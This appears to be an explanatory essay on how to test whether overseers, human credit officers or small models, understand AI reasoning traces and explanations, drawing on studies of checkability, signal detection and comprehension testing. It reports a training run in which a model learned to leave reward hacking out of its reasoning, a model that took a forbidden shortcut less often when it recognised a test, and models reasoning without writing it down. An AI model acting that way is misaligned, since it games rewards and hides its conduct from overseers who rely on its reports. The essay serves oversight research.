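2. They give a weaker model the problem and the beginning of the trace, and let it continue the reasoning and answer.
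3. They repeat this with longer and longer parts of the trace and average the weaker model's accuracy over all of them.

For example, suppose the weaker model answers correctly 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it. The average is 52.5%. The researchers used 50 points along the trace instead of four. A trace that includes its intermediate steps should help the weaker model early on, while one that skips steps should help it less. A trace could also score high by giving the answer in its first line, so a separate measure records whether the weaker model's first successes are spread along the trace or bunched together.

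The researchers scored 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models working on competition maths, logic puzzles from law school entrance exams and graduate-level science questions. The table shows seven of the 12 models, ordered from the shortest traces to the longest.

| Model | Problems solved | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 (tied) | 12 |
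| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |

Longer traces tended to rank higher for transfer utility, with a rank correlation of .68. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems and repeated itself least, but its traces ranked second to last. A developer who judged clarity by low word count would have preferred Magistral's traces, which ranked last, to Kimi's, which ranked first.

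Length did not fully explain the ranking. When the researchers removed the part of the score that length predicted, the new ranking still correlated .73 with the original. The ranking also changed little when they left out the parts of traces that already contained the answer.

Transfer utility is based only on correct traces, but an overseer mainly needs to catch wrong ones. The researchers therefore asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces were real failures. In others, a larger model had planted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end. The researchers measured the small models' precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong.

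In maths, transfer utility predicted precision well, with a correlation of .90 for planted errors and .87 for real failures. Controlling for length reduced these to .84 and .48, and with only about a dozen models, .48 could easily be due to chance. For planted errors in the logic puzzles, the correlation was .82, or .73 after controlling for length, but transfer utility did not predict what share of the errors the checker caught. For planted errors in the science questions, the correlation was .77 but fell to −.09 after controlling for length.

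The researchers suggest that the small checkers lacked the scientific knowledge they needed. A trace can include a claim that a compound has a certain property, but a checker can't confirm the claim just by following the steps. Similarly, a credit officer can't confirm an income figure without the applicant's file.

### Whether people have trouble with the same texts

People and weaker models may misread different things. A small model doesn't get bored, and it can probably follow German reasoning that an English-speaking officer couldn't read, but it may lack practical knowledge that any officer has.

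The difference between human readers and small models could matter most when traces are long. OpenReasoning's traces averaged 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words), and Gemma 3 12B's averaged 686. At typical speeds, a person would need roughly 18 minutes to read the first and two minutes to read the second. An officer with a long queue would skim the longer trace and might miss the steps that made it useful to a small model. The researchers did not test people and acknowledge that legibility could differ for them.

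The evidence is mixed on whether explanations that help language models also help people. In the experiment on predicting GPT-4's answers, explanations improved language models' predictions far more than people's. But in the prover-verifier game, solutions that became easier for small verifiers to check also became easier for people to check, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. The problems were school maths, which most adults can follow, and the benefit depended on choosing a verifier of a suitable size. A developer could reasonably use a small model to choose among drafts, but would need to test a sample with overseers before claiming that overseers find the chosen drafts easier to check.

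### Discrimination and readiness to accept

When the checker is a person, her accuracy depends on two things: how well she can tell sound outputs from flawed ones, and how suspicious she has to be before she rejects one. An explanation can change either. Suppose two judges each review the same 50 sound and 50 flawed outputs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs flagged | 20 | 35 |
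| Sound outputs flagged | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.77 | 0.00 |

B seems to be the better judge, but she mostly just flags more. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on detecting faint signals, separates the two influences. It assumes that each output strikes the judge as more or less suspicious, that flawed outputs seem more suspicious on average, and that she flags everything above some threshold. If H is the share of flawed outputs she flags and F is the share of sound ones, then:

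d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. For judge A, H is 40% and F is 10%, so d′ = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. For judge B, H is 70% and F is 30%, so d′ = 0.52 − (−0.52), which is 1.05 when calculated from unrounded values. d′ measures how different sound and flawed outputs look to the judge, and c shows where she sets her threshold for accepting them. A higher c means she is more willing to accept an output.

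The judges differ almost entirely in their thresholds. If A became as ready to reject as B, her accuracy would also rise to about 70%, although she would understand the outputs no better. With 100 judgments per judge, each d′ has an uncertainty of about ±0.3, so the difference of 0.02 is well within that uncertainty.

Accuracy also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 refusals are flawed and both judges keep their thresholds. A catches 20 flawed refusals and wrongly flags 95 sound ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%. B catches 35 but wrongly flags 285, so her accuracy is still 70%. The bank might prefer B anyway if a wrongful refusal costs much more than a second look. But it should not conclude from the test with equal numbers of flawed and sound refusals that B's explanations were clearer.

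Kirchner and colleagues reported people's accuracy, which can't fully separate these effects. Some people may have rejected any solution they could not follow, including correct ones, so part of the loss of accuracy on unreadable solutions could come from a stricter threshold for accepting them.

### How detailed traces affected model overseers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) applied signal detection theory to AI models acting as overseers. Five language models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task listed several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and the recommended restaurant either met them all or failed exactly one. The overseers also saw customer reviews, including one that revealed the failure.

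Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the trace, the account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its choice. The overseer saw no trace, a concise one in four steps, or a detailed one in which the assistant claimed to have checked each requirement in turn. In the most elaborate trace, the assistant also claimed to have double-checked one requirement. When the recommendation was flawed, this was the requirement it failed to meet. The study produced 4,551 usable judgments. The table shows the results when the reviews had no labels identifying the restaurant.

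| Trace | Flawed recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| With false double-check | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, but d′ did not. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detailed traces made the overseers more suspicious without making them worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

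The d′ figures are less certain than they look because the overseers missed very few flaws. They missed about four of some 285 flawed recommendations with no trace, and none with the detailed trace. If they had also missed four with the detailed trace, its d′ would have been about 1.9 instead of 2.66. It is safer to conclude that the traces did not hide obvious errors but did lead the overseers to reject more sound work. The study can't show whether a detailed trace would hide less obvious errors.

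Labelling each review with the name of its restaurant cut the odds of a wrong rejection to about a third. About 60% of the reasons the overseers gave for these rejections without labels were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and this complaint disappeared once labels were added. But three of the five models still rejected sound recommendations more often as the trace became more elaborate. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from 5% to 30%. The rates for the other two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, hardly changed.

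Chen and colleagues argue that the claims of checking caused this, not the length of the trace, because the longest trace was no worse than the detailed one. But the longest trace also contained the most claims of checking, so the result counts equally against their explanation. Separating the two explanations would require a long trace with no claims of checking.

A bank that used a model as overseer would have to weigh missed errors against false alarms. Chen and colleagues estimate that moving from no trace to a detailed one would be worthwhile only if a missed error cost about 15 times as much as a false alarm. The results should not be applied to human officers, because nobody tested people on these tasks, and in the studies of human reliance, explanations more often made people readier to agree. The models may also have been more suspicious because they were told that the assistant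 was sometimes wrong.

### When training changes the visible reasoning

A developer who can measure how checkable a text is may want to train a model to score well on that measure, but doing so can make the text less reliable as evidence. If a grader reads a model's reasoning and penalizes the model for cheating, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Training rewards both equally, and leaving out a sentence may well be the easier change, so the model can learn to omit the cheating from its reasoning without intending to deceive anyone.

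Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case of this. A small training run, not part of any production model, put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the work) became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

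If the signs of hacking tracked the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

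A reward for clear or checkable reasoning could have a similar effect, because a trace that mentions a lucky guess might score worse than one that leaves it out, whether the grader is a readability formula or a small verifier. Kirchner and colleagues raised this concern about their own method and, partly for this reason, suggested using a separate model to do the rewriting.

With a separate rewriter, developers can keep the original trace unchanged as evidence of what the model did. The rewritten version is useful for checking the answer, but it is poor evidence of how the model reached that answer, because the rewriter was trained to convince a checker. At the bank, the officer could check the sums in the rewritten explanation while a colleague searched the original trace for any mention of the applicant's postcode.

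## What a comprehension test for overseers would contain

Each study described so far measured one or two kinds of understanding. A bank could combine their methods in a single test for its credit officers, with questions about what an explanation states, what the system would do in other cases and whether a refusal should stand.

### Five questions about one refusal

Explanation (a) reads, "The model denied the loan because the income was low. The debt was not high." The bank could ask an officer these questions about it:

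| Question | Right answer | What it measures | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation say that the debt was high? | No | Text comprehension: what the text states | The text |
| Would paying off the debt have removed the reason it gives? | No | Text comprehension: what follows from the text | The text |
| If the income doubles and the debt stays the same, what will the system decide? | Whatever it decides when the bank tries it | Model understanding | Running the system |
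| Here is the applicant's file. Is anything wrong with the refusal or the explanation? | Depends on whether the bank has planted an error | Noticing errors | The file and the bank's lending rules |
| Would an income 10% higher have been enough? | The explanation doesn't settle this | Text comprehension: what the text leaves open | The text |

The question about what the explanation states would show whether the officer missed the word "not". To answer the question about paying off the debt, she has to work out which fact caused the refusal, so recognising a phrase isn't enough.

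The bank should mark the officer's prediction about the doubled income twice, once against what the explanation implies and once against what the system does. If the system actually refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, an officer who reads (a) correctly will expect a higher income to help, but the system will refuse again. If most officers make this mistake, the bank needs a more faithful explanation. If their predictions don't match the text either, the bank needs clearer wording or better training. The test of medicine leaflets separates finding information from understanding it for a similar reason.

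The bank should also try changing things the explanation doesn't mention. If only the postcode changes, a reader of (a) should expect another refusal, so an approval would show that the explanation left out something important.

A tester needs evidence from inside the model to mark some questions about its reasoning, such as "At which step did the model decide?" In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of nine openly available models to estimate indirectly when each one had settled on its answer, then checked whether the written trace had reached that answer yet. The two matched on only 61.9% of steps. In the most common kind of mismatch, the trace continued with more reasoning after the model seemed to have settled on its answer.

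For the question about errors, half of the cases should be sound and half flawed, so that the bank can separate officers' ability to spot flaws from their tendency to accept explanations. Some of the flawed cases should have the right decision but a wrong reason. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial maths problems for which software can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning traces, and more than half of those traces had no errors of arithmetic or form. For example, a trace could add the wrong quantity but still get the right answer because that quantity happened to equal the right one. Today's models are far larger, so the rate may not apply to them. But the bank could easily create the same kind of flaw by taking a refusal that its rules justify because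 of high debt and attaching an explanation that attributes it to low income. An officer who only worked out the decision again would agree with it and miss the false reason.

The test includes the question about a 10% higher income because the studies of charts found that people seldom recognise what an explanation leaves open. Every question about the text should offer the answer "The explanation doesn't settle this", because if only some did, officers could guess when to choose it.

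A test that covers reasoning traces needs further questions. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to make sense of a flawed trace, find the wrong steps and work out what had caused them. Several complained about the trace's length, and four couldn't connect premises to conclusions. The study collected comments instead of scores, but its findings suggest that the test should ask officers which earlier claims a conclusion depends on and which claims the model later withdrew.

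The instructions also have to say what the officer's job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants were supposed to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. An officer who reassesses every application from scratch may catch errors without reading the explanation. That is useful to the bank, but it doesn't show whether she understood the explanation.

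### Checking answers that only experts know

When only an expert can tell whether a decision is right, a test can use sandwiching, a design that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts work with a model that knows more about the subject than they do, and experts then check the results. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), researchers can judge an oversight method by how far the results supervised by non-experts fall short of those supervised by experts.

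In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

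Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Few of them could answer the questions unaided. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always agreeing with it.

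The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the person's final judgment was right. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the model told them. But in 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. A correct final judgment is therefore weak evidence that the overseer caught a mistake, so a test should ask her what was wrong.

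More recent studies have tested AI assistance on realistic work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to review debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against people who hadn't responded to the claim. The students checked seven legal requirements per case. Half had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. Students with the assistant averaged 94% accuracy, compared with about 88% for those without it, and worked 25.9% faster.

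Only 89 of the 1,428 checks in each group involved a real defect, so a student who marked everything as satisfactory would also have scored 94%. But the published rates imply that the assistant helped students catch more defects, about 75 of the 89 compared with 67 without it, while raising roughly half as many false alarms. Two of the requirements had no defects, so the study couldn't measure whether students would catch one there. A bank can avoid this problem by planting errors.

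In that study, three trained law students judged each case, and the majority answer counted as correct. On one requirement, the annotators agreed only 88% of the time, so some apparent mistakes by participants may have been mistakes in the answer key. A bank that asks experts to settle its own hard cases should report how often they disagree.

An explanation can also help less than the evidence behind it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. On 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, people judged 69.3% correctly with no help and 73.3% when they saw its search results and quotations from sources. Adding its reasoning and verdicts helped people when the fact-checker was right but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong, so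 there was no significant gain overall. The bank should therefore test some officers with only the relevant lines of the applicant's file. If they judge refusals just as well, the explanation isn't helping with that task, however clear it is.

### What the officers knew already

Officers could answer some questions from experience, so a comparison group should take the test without the explanation. For the question about errors, this group would see the file and the decision. If 70% of officers answer correctly with the explanation and 60% without it, the explanation accounts for at most 10 percentage points. Recchia and colleagues measured prior knowledge by asking the same people before and after they talked to the model. That takes fewer participants, but people may stick to an answer they have already given, so separate groups are safer.

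Scores from questions with different numbers of options also need a correction for guessing:

corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Here p is the share of correct answers and g is the share expected from guessing. A score of 71% on questions with two options becomes (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 42%. The same score on questions with four options becomes 61%. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, which is often false because a good wrong option is tempting. In the sentence-deletion experiment, people did worse than guessing on one model's traces, so their corrected score would be negative. The comparison group shows how people answer without the explanation, so the bank should rely on it more than on the formula.

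Officers should state their confidence in each answer as a probability. An officer who is 95% sure of a wrong answer is more worrying than one who is 55% sure, because she is less likely to ask a colleague. One common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The first officer's penalty is 0.90 and the second's is 0.30. Letting officers look things up may not prevent this overconfidence. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

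The test's time limit should match the time overseers have on the job. Worledge and colleagues allowed ten minutes per case, although the court's attorneys take about four on average. They chose the longer limit because the students were new to the work, but acknowledge that a shorter one could have changed the results. A bank can time its officers on ordinary days and set the limit to match. It could also give a second group unlimited time. If that group does much better, the officers need more time or a shorter text, and rewording alone may not help.

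The readers should know about as much as the real overseers do, because a text that suits novices may not suit experts. Experience also changes the results. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool of participants gained practice. After that, the quotations that had helped earlier made no significant difference, and showing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate. A bank that tested only new recruits could choose the wrong explanations for officers with a year's experience.

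### Sampling explanations as well as officers

Testing a thousand officers on two explanations would show how well officers understand those two, but it would provide little evidence about the system that wrote them. Suppose that average comprehension varies from one explanation to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five explanations, the estimate for the whole system has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, however many officers take part. With 50 explanations, it falls to 1.4 points. The test also needs many officers, since a few people who read hundreds of explanations can't represent the rest of the staff.

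A practical design would have 100 officers each read ten of 50 explanations, so that 20 officers read each one. The bank should draw the explanations at random from real decisions and add extra ones from rare but important groups, such as very long explanations or unusual loans. The analysis must allow for differences between explanations as well as between officers, because treating the 1,000 readings as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Recchia and colleagues drew each person's four questions from a pool of 192, and Jain and colleagues' statistical models allowed for some sentences being harder than others.

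Sampling matters even more for the question of whether a readability score predicts comprehension. Each explanation has one score, so 50 explanations provide only 50 points for the correlation. Suppose the observed correlation is .30. The usual way to find its uncertainty is to convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = 0.310

The standard error on this scale is 1/√(50 − 3), or 0.146. The interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 0.024 to 0.595, which converts back to correlations of about .02 and .53. The score might therefore explain anywhere from almost none of the variation in comprehension to more than a quarter of it. Having more officers read each explanation would make the averages more reliable, but the sample would still be only 50 explanations. Narrowing the interval to between .20 and .40 would take about 320 explanations.

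### Whether a cheap score adds anything

Even a well-measured correlation could arise because some topics have both longer words and harder ideas. To find out whether a readability score adds anything, the bank could do the following:

1. Predict officers' answers from the explanation's topic, each officer's result on a separate test of lending knowledge, and the difficulty of the task.
2. Add the readability score and predict the answers again.
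3. Compare the two sets of predictions on explanations that were not used to fit either one.

The bank should measure the task's difficulty using results from the group that didn't see the explanation. If it used results from officers who had read it, the difficulty measure would already include any effect of bad wording, leaving nothing for the readability score to predict.

Here is an example of how much the first step can matter. Suppose readability scores correlate .30 with comprehension, and familiarity of the topic correlates .50 with both. The correlation between score and comprehension among equally familiar topics is:

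(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.07

The score would then explain less than 1% of the remaining variation. If the links to topic were weaker, more of the original correlation would remain, so the bank has to measure those links.

Readability scores should be compared with simple measures such as word count, because such a comparison can change how a result looks. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor, a model that checks another model's work. The other model had answered questions that sometimes included a false claim that an expert favoured a wrong answer. The monitor was given the reasoning trace, the final answer and the correct answer, and in all 22 cases it correctly identified whether the false claim had changed the model's answer. But a rule that used only the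 final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the trace helped.

A readability score that adds only a little could still serve as a first screen. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 explanations would confuse most officers, and the 100 with the worst scores include 15 of them. A reviewer who read those 100 would find three times as many confusing explanations as in a random 100. But the other 900 would still include 35, so the bank would also have to test a random sample of the 900. The screen would probably be most useful when several systems write the explanations, because the formulas predict best across a wide range of texts.

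### Cost, and questions that people or models anticipate

The test takes far more work than applying a formula. In one round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, people made about 14 judgments per hour. At that pace, the 1,000 readings would take about 70 hours, and adding a group without the explanation and another with only the file would bring the total to about 210. The bank would also have to write and check 250 questions. Expert answers take even longer. In the study of debt cases, trained annotators took 14.1 minutes per case on average, and each case required three annotators.

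A large bank would have the resources to run the full test before introducing a system, but not to run it for every explanation. It could then add a few test cases to officers' ordinary work each week and repeat the full test after a major change to the system. Giving each officer only some of the questions on each explanation would also save time, though the results for individual officers would be less precise.

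Officers will learn what to expect if the test cases are too similar. If every planted error is a wrong income, for example, they will check the income and skip the rest. The bank should vary the type of error and replace questions that officers have seen. Officers who expect errors in half of the cases may also be more suspicious than usual. Hiding fewer errors in everyday work would give a more realistic measure of what they catch, but collecting enough cases would take much longer.

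A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice reports a tentative experiment with one of Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version of the model. The experiment wasn't about explanations, but a system could write more careful ones if it recognised a comprehension test. The bank can reduce this risk by choosing explanations from past decisions instead of asking the system to write new ones.

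The developer should not train the system on the test questions either, because it could learn to leave out whatever they don't ask about.

### Reasoning that never reaches the text

An officer can't learn about reasoning that the model never wrote down by reading its text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

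One of these changes is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. Deciding on an ordinary loan is probably much easier than the problems GPT-6 Astra solved.

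Written reasoning may well keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their initial training improves their text prediction, and that later training can make them better at controlling what they write in their traces. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models grow more intelligent.

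Officers could therefore get full marks on what explanations state, imply and leave open while learning less and less about the system. The questions about changed applications are a partial safeguard, because the bank marks them against the system's behaviour. If officers understand the text as well as before but their predictions get worse, the explanations have probably become less faithful. But the bank can only try the changes it thinks of, so if it never changes the postcode, it won't find out that the postcode matters.

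### Reporting the evidence for each link

A single comprehension score would hide these differences. In a November 2026 paper on separate evidence, Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should publish a short "licensing statement". It would define the claimed property and identify the material the researchers examined: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, or the explanation shown to users. It would also list every link between the evidence and the claim and label each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some of those links are only assumed but none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

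In the researchers' example, a university wants to know whether a tutoring system gives way to false claims of authority. The traces mentioned the claim in 73% of the cases examined, but the researchers' tests did not establish that the traces reflected the model's internal computation. The researchers label that link unsupported, so the university should not show students the traces as an account of how the system reached its answers. It may still use the monitor to flag answers swayed by false claims in cases like those tested, because the monitor got all 22 right.

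The labels can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. With only 22 cases, the monitor's true accuracy could be as low as about 85%, and a reader cannot learn from the label "supported" that the trace was unnecessary. A statement should therefore include the number of cases and the result of the simplest alternative method.

The proposal is mainly about monitors, but a bank could adapt it to human overseers by adding a link for whether they understand the text. Suppose a bank has asked its officers only about what explanations state, imply and leave open, and they did well. Its statement might look like this:

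| Link | Evidence needed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| From the system's reasons to the explanation | Decisions on changed applications | Assumed |
| From the explanation to the officer's understanding of it | Questions about the text, compared with a group that didn't read it | Supported |
| From the officer's understanding to her decision | Planted errors, mixed with sound cases | Assumed |

The bank could claim that its officers understand the explanations, but any claim that they understand the system would be conditional. The bank would have to withdraw that second claim if changing the postcode alone turned refusals into approvals.
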